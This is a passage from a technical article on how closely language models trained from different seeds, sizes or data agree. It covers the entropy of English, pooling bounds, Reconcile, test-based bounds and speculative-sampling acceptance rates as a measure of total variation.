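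These values are much larger than those from the Chinchilla formulas. Part of the difference probably comes from the test text, which is newer than the models and has a slightly different distribution from their training data. Another part may come from uncertainty in the floor, whose range is about 0.35 nats per token wide, more than any excess in the Chinchilla table. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results.

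Checking a model's calibration is no substitute for estimating the floor. A model is calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% occur 70% of the time. A perfect predictor is calibrated, but so are some much worse models. The same paper gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language, which is perfectly calibrated but has a loss far above the entropy. Real models appear to have the same problem to a lesser degree. The corrections improved the loss of 45 public models by less than 0.34%, so very little of their excess loss seems to come from miscalibration. Most of it must come from failing to use information in the context.

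Outsiders cannot make even these rough estimates for the strongest current models. Developers of the leading closed models do not generally publish losses from the first stage of training, and a loss measured on the released chatbot would not help much because the chatbot has been trained further. Estimates therefore come from models whose developers release the weights from the first stage.

### The entropy of English

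In 1951, long before neural scaling laws, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. He calculated roughly 1 bit per character from how often they were right, and he took the results to mean that the figure levels off after about 100 characters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fitted a decline in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the context. If that decline continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero, and a reader with enough context could predict almost everything.

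Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's game using four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in place of people. They gave each model real text and recorded its code length (log loss in bits) at every position. For their main comparison, they averaged over 30,000 passages of web text, most of them 4,096 tokens long, and converted the results from tokens to characters.

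On web text, the code length was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters. The decline was far slower than the tenfold drop between 100 and 10,000 characters that Hilberg's 1/√n formula would suggest. The code length also kept falling on encyclopedia articles. Poetry had much longer code lengths, which seemed to level off.

A model's average code length is an upper bound on the entropy, because its excess loss cannot be negative. The plateau in poetry could therefore mean either that distant lines do not help predict the next one or that the models have not learned to use them. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. When they trained one of the four models themselves, its predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much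 more slowly. Models may thus have more excess loss in long contexts than in short ones.

The long-range structure does not seem to be an artefact of the models. A direct count of character pairs in web text showed that characters thousands of positions apart still carry a little information about each other.

Three of the four models had almost identical average code lengths for contexts beyond 1,000 characters, but the four curves differed noticeably for contexts under 100 characters. Equal losses are only weak evidence that the models agree on individual predictions.

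Other estimates vary with the text and the method. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) gives an "effective" entropy for 10,000 short extracts from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan et al., 2026) reports the loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from Reddit.

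| Source | Text | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Printed English, human guessers | about 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit fiction | about 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Kishino and colleagues | Extracts from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes | 0.71 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.46 (range 0.38 to 0.48) |

The first two rows report how well actual predictors did, while the last estimates how well an ideal one could do. The texts also differ, so the four rows don't all measure the same quantity. Even so, a gap of 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.3 nats per token, so any of these differences in the floor would greatly change the limit on TV.

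Researchers have also not settled whether the entropy levels off above zero. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), they now consider Hilberg's original conjecture too strong, and in the modern version the entropy per character falls slowly towards a positive limit as the context gets longer. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) treats the question as open. No finite experiment can settle it, because a curve still falling at 10,000 characters could flatten later or continue towards zero.

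Researchers have recently proposed several theories to explain the slow decline. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the entropy given n tokens of context approaches its limit as a power of n, and they measured an exponent of −0.325 on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories written by a language model. At that rate, making the context 100 times longer would leave 22% of the gap between the entropy and its limit. In their theory, a model can use a longer context only after it has been trained on enough data to detect correlations at that distance. This predicts how fast the loss falls with more data, and the prediction matched their experiments. For TinyStories, the theory implies that halving the excess loss takes about 43 times as much text.

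*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) treats a language as a random draw from a large family of grammars and, with some further assumptions, reproduces how uncertainty falls with context. These grammars can generate text with any entropy down to almost zero, so the theory alone does not determine the level at which uncertainty stops falling. Scheibner and colleagues suggest a related picture in which each text has a hidden property, such as its topic, that a reader infers more precisely as the text goes on. The decline would then stop once the reader knew that property, but their data imply a final level below half a bit per character.

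Zhong and colleagues instead start from the structure of a text. They split each story into at most four coherent parts, then split those parts again, down to single tokens. If all splits are equally likely, the resulting tree has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the loss of 2.56 nats they measured for the Llama model. The match is intriguing but hard to interpret, because the tree's entropy measures uncertainty about where the parts begin and end, and it is not obvious why this should equal uncertainty about the words. The model's loss is also only an upper bound on the entropy of the stories.

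If the entropy of text fell to zero in the limit of infinite context, that would matter less for two actual models than it seems to, because the lowest expected loss they can reach is the entropy given their finite context.

### Contexts that occur only once

All these estimates assume that each context has a true distribution over next tokens. One could measure that distribution by counting what follows each occurrence of the context, but most long contexts occur only once.

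*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) discusses the same problem for events such as tomorrow's weather, using two possible worlds. In one, the probability of rain is ½ every day. In the other, God chose a random half of all days before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and to stay dry on the rest. Each date occurs only once, so nobody could use weather records to tell the two worlds apart.

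The excess loss of a forecaster, however, depends on which world is real. A forecaster who says ½ every day has a loss of 0.69 nats in both. In the first world, this equals the entropy, so the excess loss is zero. Any two forecasters with that loss must then agree exactly. In the second world, the entropy is zero, so the same forecasters have an excess loss of 0.69 nats, and the TV between them can be at most 0.87. The second world corresponds to text in which every long context has one predetermined next token. If those contexts never repeat, no amount of text could rule this out.

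Data can still show that a forecast is not optimal. Roth and colleagues note that if someone predicted the weather on new days better than chance, anyone who believed the probability was always ½ would have to admit they were wrong. Similarly, a new language model with a lower loss proves that the entropy is lower than the old model's loss. But where contexts do not repeat, losses cannot set a lower bound on the entropy without an assumption about how the text arises. Losses alone can therefore refute a claim that a model is near the entropy, but cannot confirm it.

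One such assumption is that similar contexts have similar continuations. An insurer cannot observe Alice's probability of dying next year, but can observe what fraction of people like her die. That fraction depends on how people are grouped, and grouping them by age and blood pressure gives a different answer from grouping them by job and weight. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For text, one could group contexts by their last five words, by genre or by author, and each choice would give the next word a different probability. Even models that match the observed averages in a great many such groups at once can differ from each other. Roth and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid's result that forecasts which match the averages in every group a computer could define must eventually agree, but two such forecasters may still differ substantially on any finite set of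 data.

Without true probabilities, the entropy and the excess loss have no definite value, so the argument can no longer assume that both models are close to D. The pooling identity still holds because the entropy cancels out of it, and one can measure the average gain from pooling, −log BC, on any test text. One can therefore replace the entropy with the lowest loss anyone can reach. If no available predictor, including the pooled model, beats the two models' average loss by more than ε, then their average −log BC is at most ε, whatever the true probabilities are and even if none exist. Roth and colleagues defend a similar position on yes-or-no forecasts, arguing that two forecasters who disagree substantially can always use data to refute and improve at least one of their models.

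## Can agreement be forced without reaching the entropy?

The pooling identity implies that if pooling two models brings no improvement at all, they must give the same probabilities in every context that occurs, even if both predict poorly.

This improvement is measured from the average of their two losses, which can be higher than the better model's loss. If q's loss is 0.1 nats higher than p's, a pooled model that only matches p still beats the average by 0.05 nats, which allows a TV of up to 0.31.

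To predict agreement without measuring the gain from pooling, we need a reason to think that pooling would not help. One possible reason is that a larger model would not help. Two models run side by side are themselves a larger model, so if no larger model would do better, pooling the two would not do better either.

### Anchoring two models to their midpoint

Eaton and colleagues develop this idea for models that predict a number. Let f₁ and f₂ be two such models, and let the midpoint model f̄ predict the average of their two predictions. With MSE for mean squared error,

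average of (f₁ − f₂)² = 2 MSE(f₁) + 2 MSE(f₂) − 4 MSE(f̄)

For example, suppose the true value is 10 and the models predict 13 and 9. Their errors are 3 and −1, and their midpoint, 11, has an error of 1. The right side is 18 + 2 − 4 = 16, which is the squared difference between the predictions. In general, for errors r₁ and r₂, the identity is (r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)², where (r₁ + r₂)² is four times the midpoint's squared error.

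Statisticians have long used this identity to show that averaging models reduces error. Eaton and colleagues instead use it to bound disagreement, which doesn't require building the midpoint model. Unpredictable noise in the outcomes adds the same amount to all three errors and cancels. Because the models are compared with their midpoint rather than with a perfect predictor, they can have large errors and still be guaranteed to agree closely, provided that averaging them would not reduce those errors much.

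The next step is to limit how good the midpoint can be. Take two neural networks with n internal nodes each, feed both the same input and average their outputs. The combination is a single network with 2n internal nodes. If R(n) is the lowest error that any network with n nodes can reach, the midpoint's error is therefore at least R(2n). When both models have errors within η of R(n), the identity gives

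average of (f₁ − f₂)² ≤ 4 [ R(n) − R(2n) + η ]

The difference R(n) − R(2n) is how much the lowest achievable error falls when the network's size doubles from n to 2n. If this difference is small, any two near-best networks of size n must make similar predictions, though their weights can be completely different. The same reasoning applies to regression trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no tests, because attaching a copy of one tree to every leaf of another gives a tree of twice the depth that can output their average.

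Models can be bad even where the curve is flat. Eaton and colleagues illustrate this with stacking, which trains k models independently and combines their predictions by linear regression. Suppose that nearly every training run produces a useless model, but a very rare one produces a perfect predictor. Two people who each stack a handful of models will almost certainly get only useless ones. Their errors are high, doubling k does not help, and their predictions agree. The curve drops only when k is large enough to include the rare perfect model.

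For stacking, the bound on the expected disagreement is four times the drop in expected error from k models to 2k, and the paper proves that no factor below 4 would work in general. In the example that shows this, each model equals the true answer plus a little noise of its own, with variance v. Combining k models leaves an error of about v/k, and doubling k reduces the error by about v/(2k). Two separate stacks of k models have unrelated errors, so their average squared difference is about 2v/k, which is four times that reduction. The proof that no smaller factor works does not extend to neural networks.

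A learning curve must flatten somewhere, because error cannot fall below zero. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the error can fall by 0.0025 or more in at most 400 doublings, so some network with no more than 2^400 nodes satisfies the bound with a typical disagreement of 0.1. That is more nodes than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the guarantee is useless without evidence that the curve flattens earlier. Eaton and colleagues cite scaling laws as evidence, because when the error above the floor falls as a power of network size, the gain from doubling the size falls as the same power. They add that deployed models should agree if developers do not pass up large improvements from slightly bigger models.

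The paper extends these results to predictions with several components and to any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction, whatever the outcome. The factor 4 becomes 8/μ. For squared error, including squared error on a list of predicted probabilities, μ = 2, so the factor is still 4.

Log loss over a vocabulary does not qualify, because it does not curve in every direction. If the next token is "sofa", the loss depends only on the probability of "sofa", so moving probability from "mat" to "roof" does not change it. Writing predictions as logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, does not help, because adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged.

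### A bound for log loss

The pooled model can replace the midpoint. The bound below is derived separately, by combining the side-by-side construction with the pooling identity.

Let L(n) be the lowest loss on D that any network of size n can reach with any choice of weights. Suppose p and q both have size n and losses of at most L(n) + η. Run them side by side and average their logits. The softmax, the last step of every standard language model, turns the averaged logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the result is exactly the pooled model. Its size is about 2n, so its loss is at least L(2n), and therefore

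average of −log BC(p, q) ≤ L(n) − L(2n) + η

If L(n) follows a power law, E + A/n^α, then doubling n lowers the loss by (1 − 2^−α) A/n^α, which doesn't depend on the irreducible loss E. With α = 0.34, about the value in both Chinchilla fits, this reduction is 21% of the size term A/n^α. Two models that are the best possible for their size would then agree far more closely than their excess loss alone implies.

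The difficulty is η, because no real model reaches L(n), the best loss for a given size with unlimited data and perfect training. η includes at least the data term of the scaling law. The table uses the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues.

| | Chinchilla | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from doubling the size, L(n) − L(2n) | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Limit on TV if η = 0 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Data term | 0.075 | 0.031 |
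| Limit on TV if η is the data term | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Limit on TV from the excess over E | 0.52 | 0.37 |

With η included, the new limits are only moderately tighter than the old ones. They also bring back some of the uncertainty about the floor, because estimating the data term requires extrapolating to unlimited data.

The calculation assumes that the fitted size term describes the best possible networks, but the term was fitted to networks from one training recipe. It also assumes that the family of networks contains the pooled model at size 2n. Doubling the width of a standard transformer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so a family that grows this way may contain the pooled model only at about 4n. The gain to allow for would then be 38% of the size term instead of 21%. Even that is approximate, because a transformer's normalisation steps would mix the two halves.

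A developer can avoid η by using the losses of trained models for both L(n) and L(2n), but only if the larger trained model is at least as good as two pooled smaller ones. In that case, the developer could train one model, train another of twice the size on the same data, and treat a small difference in loss as proof of agreement.

### Pooling models trained on limited data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) directly compared larger models with pooled ones to learn how best to use a fixed amount of text when computing power is unlimited. Most of their experiments trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. They measured loss on 4 million held-out tokens from the same source.

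With standard settings, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one because it overfitted, learning quirks of the training text that did not carry over to new text. The researchers then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, and a fitted power law levelled off at 3.43 nats.

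They also trained several models that differed only in seed and averaged their logits to form the pooled model. The table shows the main results for 200 million training tokens.

| Model or models | Loss |
|---|---|
| One 300M model, tuned to be used alone | 3.57 |
| Fitted limit for single models of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Fitted limit for pooling ever more of the 300M models tuned to be used alone | 3.34 |
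| One 300M model, tuned for pooling | 3.71 |
| Eight 300M models tuned for pooling, pooled | 3.32 |
| Fitted limit for pooling ever more of the 300M models tuned for pooling | 3.27 |
| Fitted limit for pooling ever more models of ever larger size | 3.17 |

Pooling three of the models with a loss of 3.57 was enough to beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues trained the eight models that reached 3.32 together differently, with more passes over the data and less weight decay. This raised each model's own loss to 3.71 but lowered the loss of the pool. The gain from pooling these eight is therefore 3.71 − 3.32 = 0.39 nats. Measured against the best single model of the same size, at 3.57, it would be only 0.25.

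This gain directly measures how much the models disagree. The pooled log-probability of a token, log g, is the average of the K models' log-probabilities, log p, minus a constant, log Z, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging log g − log p over the K models therefore gives −log Z for every token, so a weighted average over tokens is the same whatever the weights. Weighting by D gives the gain from pooling, and weighting by g gives the average KL divergence from the pooled model to its members, which must therefore equal the gain. In the contexts of the held-out text, this divergence averaged 0.39 nats across the eight members.

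The paper only plots the losses for pairs of models, but one can estimate them from its finding that the loss above the limit falls roughly as 1/K. For the models tuned to be used alone, the limit is 0.23 nats below a single model's loss, so pooling two should lower the loss by about half of that, or 0.12 nats. This estimates the average −log BC between two seeds, and it allows a TV of up to about 0.45. If the disagreement were equal in all contexts, the TV would be at least 0.11.

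This disagreement cannot be seen in the individual models' losses. Across five runs that differed in both initial weights and data order, the standard deviation of the loss was only 0.008 nats. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of pooling, with data order mattering slightly more.

A curve that is flat in model size therefore does not show that models agree. According to the fitted curves, doubling the size of an extremely large single model trained on these 200 million tokens would barely lower its loss, but pooling many such models would lower the loss from at least 3.43 to about 3.17. The paper describes its limits as rough estimates, and the 3.17 figure comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves. The measured losses of the pooled 300M models are firmer evidence, but comparing them with single models of any size still relies on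 a fitted limit.

The log-loss bound still holds, because the trained models were far from the best possible networks of their size. Kim and colleagues showed this by distillation, in which one model learns from text that other models generate. They trained a new 300M model on the original 200 million tokens mixed with text generated by members of the eight-model group. Its loss was 3.36, which is 0.21 nats lower than that of the best 300M model they had trained in the ordinary way. In the bound, η was therefore at least 0.21, far more than the gain from doubling the size.

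Ordinary training also fails to find the pooled model when the network is large enough to represent it. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues connected ten models and trained them as one, and the result beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. The models would have had to be trained separately to make different errors that averaging could cancel. The loss a larger network reaches in training is therefore a poor guide to what pooling could achieve.

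These experiments are an extreme case because the 300M model had less than one training token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The researchers repeated them with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each method's best loss as data increased. The curves for single and pooled models had nearly the same exponent, about 0.23 to 0.24, and all levelled off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If the true exponents and limits are equal, the advantage of pooling shrinks by about 42% with each tenfold increase in data. Agreement would then come from approaching the entropy, but results from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens are weak evidence about models trained on trillions.

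Pooling also helped models that shared most of their training. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of Meta's pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks and all eight pooled averaged 40.6%, so the copies must still have disagreed in ways that affected their answers.

### Correcting two models until they agree

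When pooling reveals a disagreement, the data can also help resolve it. Roth and colleagues describe a procedure called Reconcile for two models that forecast yes-or-no events, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a year.

1. Find the patients for whom the two forecasts differ substantially. If there are very few, stop.
2. Split them into those for whom A's forecast is higher and those for whom B's is higher, and take the larger group. Suppose A is higher, with an average forecast of 40% against B's 20%.
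3. Look up how many patients in the group returned. Suppose it was 25%. A is off by 15 percentage points and B by 5.
4. Correct the model that is further off, by subtracting 15 points from A's forecast for every patient in the group.
5. Compare the corrected A with B, and repeat.

Whatever rate the records show in step 3, at least one model's average must be off by at least 10 points, because the two averages differ by 20. Correcting that model always improves it, because shifting its forecasts in a group to match the observed average lowers the squared error there by the square of the shift, here 0.15², or 0.0225.

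That improvement limits the number of rounds. If each group contains at least a share s of all patients and the two averages differ by at least d, each round lowers one model's overall squared error by at least s·d²/4. The two errors add up to at most 2 at the start, so the process ends within 8/(s·d²) rounds. With groups of 5% and differences of 20 points, the limit is 4,000 rounds, and models that start with reasonable forecasts need fewer. The amount of data required does not depend on how complicated the models are. Roth and colleagues show that it is not much more than the amount needed to estimate the average outcome in a single group of the relevant size.

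The procedure guarantees agreement but not accuracy. Each correction moves a model closer to the truth in squared error, but the process stops once the models agree, which may happen before they reach the truth. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of rain every day already agree, so the procedure would correct neither of them, even if the weather on each day was fixed in advance.

Even so, equally accurate models that disagree are common in machine learning. Roth and colleagues attribute this to searching for the best model within a restricted class, such as networks with a particular architecture. Reconcile can produce a model outside that class, because each correction adds a rule that the original architecture may not be able to express. Similarly, the eight 300M-parameter models that Kim and colleagues pool amount to a network of 2.4 billion parameters, which is outside the class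 of 300M models.

The guarantee also doesn't cover everyone. If the corrected models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, someone in the other 1% may have good reason to object to a decision based on either forecast. Roth and colleagues reply that because such people are few, a panel of experts could examine their cases, or the decision-maker could use whichever forecast favours the person. More data can reduce the share of people left out, but never to zero.

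For language models, Reconcile is mainly an argument that a known disagreement need not persist. It applies to one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the next token is a verb, while a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens. The agreement holds between the corrected models, after someone has compared the originals and changed their forecasts, so it does not imply that two models agree at the end of training.

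### Tests that look at a few tokens at a time

The text-level bound on TV becomes useless after a few dozen tokens because it counts any detectable difference. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses a weaker standard that counts only differences a simple test can detect. A test takes a piece of real text and the k tokens that follow it, and either flags those tokens or does not. It might flag ungrammatical sentences or wrong sums. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags a model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. If a grammar test flags 8% of the model's continuations and 3% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.05.

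A test with an advantage of *a* can be used to improve the model. The corrected model divides the text into blocks of *k* tokens, multiplies the original probability of every block that the test flags by e^(−*a*), and rescales the probabilities. Cao and Vempala prove that, for the best choice of where the first block starts, this lowers the loss by at least *a*²/(4*k*) nats per token. The corrected model is somewhat larger than the original because it contains the test. So if no slightly larger model has a loss lower by at least that amount, no small test can have an advantage of *a*.

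The main theorem turns this into a training rule for recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The rule compares the lowest-loss network of a given size with the lowest-loss network of a slightly larger size. If the larger network improves the loss by less than a²/(4k), the smaller one is kept. Otherwise, the size is increased again. When the starting size is drawn at random from a large enough range, the rule has at least a 90% chance of stopping after two sizes. It can be applied without knowing what the tests are. As in the work of Eaton and colleagues, the guarantee comes from a flat stretch of the learning curve, however high the loss is there.

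Two models that both satisfy the guarantee must be close to each other by the same standard. If no small test can distinguish either model from real text with an advantage above 0.1, then no small test can tell the two models apart on continuations of real text with an advantage above 0.2.

A developer could hardly check the condition. For an advantage of 0.1 over 100 tokens, the improvement from a slightly larger model has to be below 0.000025 nats per token. Kim and colleagues measured seed-to-seed variation about 300 times larger than that. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each model size. Their distilled model showed that this is false for ordinary training on limited text.

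Computing time is another obstacle. The size of the network in the theorem grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially with k. To correct the probability of a single token, the construction adds up the probabilities of all possible k-token continuations. Some of this extra computation is hard to avoid, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If a document says "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a small test can check the proposed factors by multiplying them, but a model has to find them.

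Cao and Vempala write that their result addresses the accumulation of errors in long generated texts, but it does so only within a window of k tokens, because every test starts from a real prefix. Braverman and colleagues described a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance per token of switching permanently to random words. In the 20 tokens after a real prefix, it has only a 2% chance of switching, so no test of any size with a 20-token window can have an advantage above 0.02. Yet most of the model's 1,000-token texts end in gibberish. Making the window as long as the document would detect this, but the required network size and the bound on its running time would then grow with the document's length.

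## How much do trained models disagree in practice?

The bounds are upper limits on disagreement, so real models may agree far more closely. Anyone with access to two models' probabilities can measure their disagreement by running both on the same text. The cleanest comparisons use open models that differ only in seed, the random number that sets a training run's initial weights and data order.

### Models that differ only in seed

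Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. At every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), they ran the seeds on the same 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set and averaged the KL divergence between the seeds' next-token distributions.

The loss fell throughout training, but the seeds did not steadily become more alike.

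| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Giving each token its overall frequency, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use the context |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | Making better use of long contexts |

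The last phase begins around when the models form induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue patterns seen earlier in the context. The smallest models hardly reconverge, and they finish training about as far apart as they were when their weights were random.

These results are consistent with the bound. At step 256 the excess loss is so large that the bound would allow the seeds to differ almost completely. They agree because they all make the same mistake of assigning "the" a probability equal to its overall frequency in English, even after a word that "the" could never follow.

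The pooling identity makes this precise by separating errors the two models share, which remain in the pooled model's excess loss, from errors they don't share, which account for the gain from pooling. When both models predict plain word frequencies, so does the pooled model, and all the excess loss is shared. Suppose two models trained from different seeds each start with an excess loss of 4 nats, all shared, and later reach 2 nats, of which 0.2 is not shared. Both are now much closer to the true distribution but further from each other, so agreement between models is no evidence that they are accurate.

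Some earlier studies compared models trained from different seeds by correlating their log losses on the same tokens. This correlation can misrepresent how much the models' probabilities differ. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that it would be near zero for two untrained models, even though both give nearly uniform probabilities. Two models that predict word frequencies at different temperatures would have a correlation near one, but their probabilities could be far apart.

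Averages also hide large differences between tokens. By the end of training, models trained from different seeds agree well on frequent tokens, but they disagree more on infrequent tokens than they did at the start. They agree better on function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Because function words are also more frequent, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, word class and model size, and it supported the same conclusions. Among content words, models converge more on verbs than on nouns, though they converge less on participles such as "running" and "broken" than on simpler verb forms.

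The divergence varies widely across the paper's sample tokens. It is only 0.01 to 0.07 where the next token is a fragment such as "ptions" or "oration", which usually completes a word. It is about 0.41 for "known", "visual" and "whether", which are in the middle of the range, and 2.87 for the capitalised fragment "LEY". If these figures are in nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the TV for the mid-range tokens to about 0.45.

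The same phases appeared when the models were tested on preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Models trained instead to fill in missing words also diverged and then slowly reconverged, though their checkpoints begin too late to show the earlier phases. The main results come from a few thousand English tokens and models with at most 410 million parameters. Larger models reconverge faster within that range, which suggests that much larger ones may agree better but does not show how much better.

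### Disagreement over whole texts

Kishino and colleagues compared models using the probabilities they give to whole texts, which also works for models with different tokenisers. They recorded the log-probability that each model gave to every one of their 10,000 extracts from the Pile. For two models p and q, let d be the difference between their log-probabilities for one extract. The estimate of the KL divergence between the models is half the variance of d:

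KL(p, q) ≈ ½ × average over extracts of (d − average of d)²

To derive this, let r = log(q/p) on text sampled from p. The average of q/p is exactly 1, because q's probabilities sum to 1. For small r, q/p is about 1 + r + ½r², so the average of −r, which is the KL divergence, must be about half the average of r².

The table gives the estimates in bits per byte. The first two rows compare Pythia models at the end of training, and the other rows give medians over many public models.

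| Comparison | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Different seeds, 410M parameters | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Different sizes, 410M to 6.9B parameters | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs across all model types | 2.2 |

For scale, the lowest average loss of any model on these extracts is 0.71 bits per byte, which serves as the estimate of the extracts' entropy.

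A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to about 97 bits over an average extract of 972 bytes. On average, a text of that length generated by one seed would be 2^97 times as probable under that seed as under the other, so someone with both models could almost always tell which had generated it.

At four to five bytes per token, the divergence between seeds is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token, similar to that of the middling tokens in Fehlauer and colleagues' list. For similar distributions, −log BC is about a quarter of the KL divergence, as in the sleeping cat example. Pooling two seeds should therefore reduce the loss by at most about 0.1 nats per token.

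Pythia-12B's excess loss of about 0.8 nats per token on recent web text allows a TV of up to 0.89 between two models, and the 410M model's excess should be larger. A pooling gain of 0.1 allows only 0.43. On these figures, models trained from different seeds agree much better than their losses guarantee, and at least seven-eighths of their excess loss comes from shared errors. The comparison is rough because it combines results from different texts, but two small models with the same architecture and data would plausibly miss many of the same things.

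The larger values in the table are harder to trust. The estimate relies on an expansion that requires small differences, but the log-probabilities that two seeds give to an extract typically differ by about 12 nats. The estimate can still work if this difference is the sum of many small, unrelated differences between tokens, because their variances then add up just as their KL divergences do. But if one model is consistently better on source code and the other on fiction, the token differences within a text all have the same sign, and the variance of their sum grows faster than the KL divergence.

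Suppose each model is perfect on half of the extracts and has an excess loss of 0.01 bits per byte on the other half. The true divergence is about 0.01, but the formula gives about 0.044. This overestimate grows with the size of the difference and the length of the texts.

The divergence of 1.7 bits per byte between the smallest and largest Pythia models may be inflated in this way. A KL divergence is only part of a loss, so one model's loss on the other's text would have to be at least 1.7 bits per byte, more than twice the best loss on the Pile extracts. The value for 8-bit rounding is also suspicious, since developers use this method because it usually changes a model's behaviour little. Kishino and colleagues found that rounding shifted the log-probabilities of different Llama 2 models in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. This suggests that rounding has a systematic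 effect on certain texts, and the formula exaggerates that kind of difference.

The estimate for seeds is probably more reliable, since two seeds are unlikely to specialise in different kinds of text. It may be somewhat low, because Kishino and colleagues removed the 3% of texts whose log-probabilities jumped most between checkpoints before making the Pythia comparisons. They also excluded two of the nine 410M seeds because their training loss spiked. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of those two among the five seeds they used.

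### Measuring TV by speculative sampling

A technique for speeding up text generation measures TV directly. In speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and a larger target model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. As *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes the method, if the draft model has distribution q and the target has distribution p, the procedure for each token is:

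1. Draw a token x from q.
2. Accept it with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. If it is rejected, draw a replacement with probability proportional to p(x) − q(x), among the tokens for which this is positive.

The chance of drawing x and then accepting it is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so adding up over all tokens gives

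acceptance rate = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q| = 1 − TV(p, q)

Step 3 makes up exactly the shortfall on tokens that q underrates, so the final output follows p.

Suppose model A drafts the next word for the sleeping cat and model B checks it. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.40 for "sofa", 0.25 for "mat" and 0.15 for "roof". These sum to 0.80, or 1 minus the TV of 0.20, so the models match 80% of the time. No other way of drawing one token from each model could make them match more often, because both can be "sofa" at most 40% of the time, and the same limit applies to the other words at their smaller probabilities. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) contrasts this with drawing from each model independently, which can produce different tokens even when the models are identical. With independent draws, models A and B would match only 36.5% of the time.

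*TVP* (2026) notes that with greedy decoding, a draft token is accepted only if it is the target model's most likely token, so the acceptance rate no longer equals 1 − TV.

Acceptance rates also test whether disagreement on real text predicts disagreement on generated text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured TV on existing text and used it to predict acceptance on text the models sampled. The mean error was at most 1.3%, even when the draft was a different model rather than a compressed version of the target. KL divergence was a worse guide to how often greedy choices differed. After calibration on a general corpus, predictions from KL were off by 17% for compressed versions and 44% for different models, compared with about 4% for TV. This is another reason not to treat Kishino and colleagues' scale as a measure of how often models choose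 differently.

The theoretical bounds imply a minimum acceptance rate in speculative decoding, where a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. If two models each had the excess loss of 0.075 nats that the newer Chinchilla formula predicts for Llama 3 405B, each would accept at least 63% of the other's tokens on average over real text. Reported acceptance rates mostly reflect disagreement between a weak model and a strong one, because the draft model is usually much smaller than the target.

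Models of different sizes disagree most where one has learned something the other hasn't. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, compared small and large Llama models on Wikipedia articles written after their training data ended. The models were usually uncertain in the same places. Where only the small model was uncertain, the next word tended to be part of a date, a person's name or a technical term. Many sentences can begin "Vänern is", so both models should spread their probability over many possible next words there. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that has learned the answer should put most of its probability on it.

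### Models trained on different text

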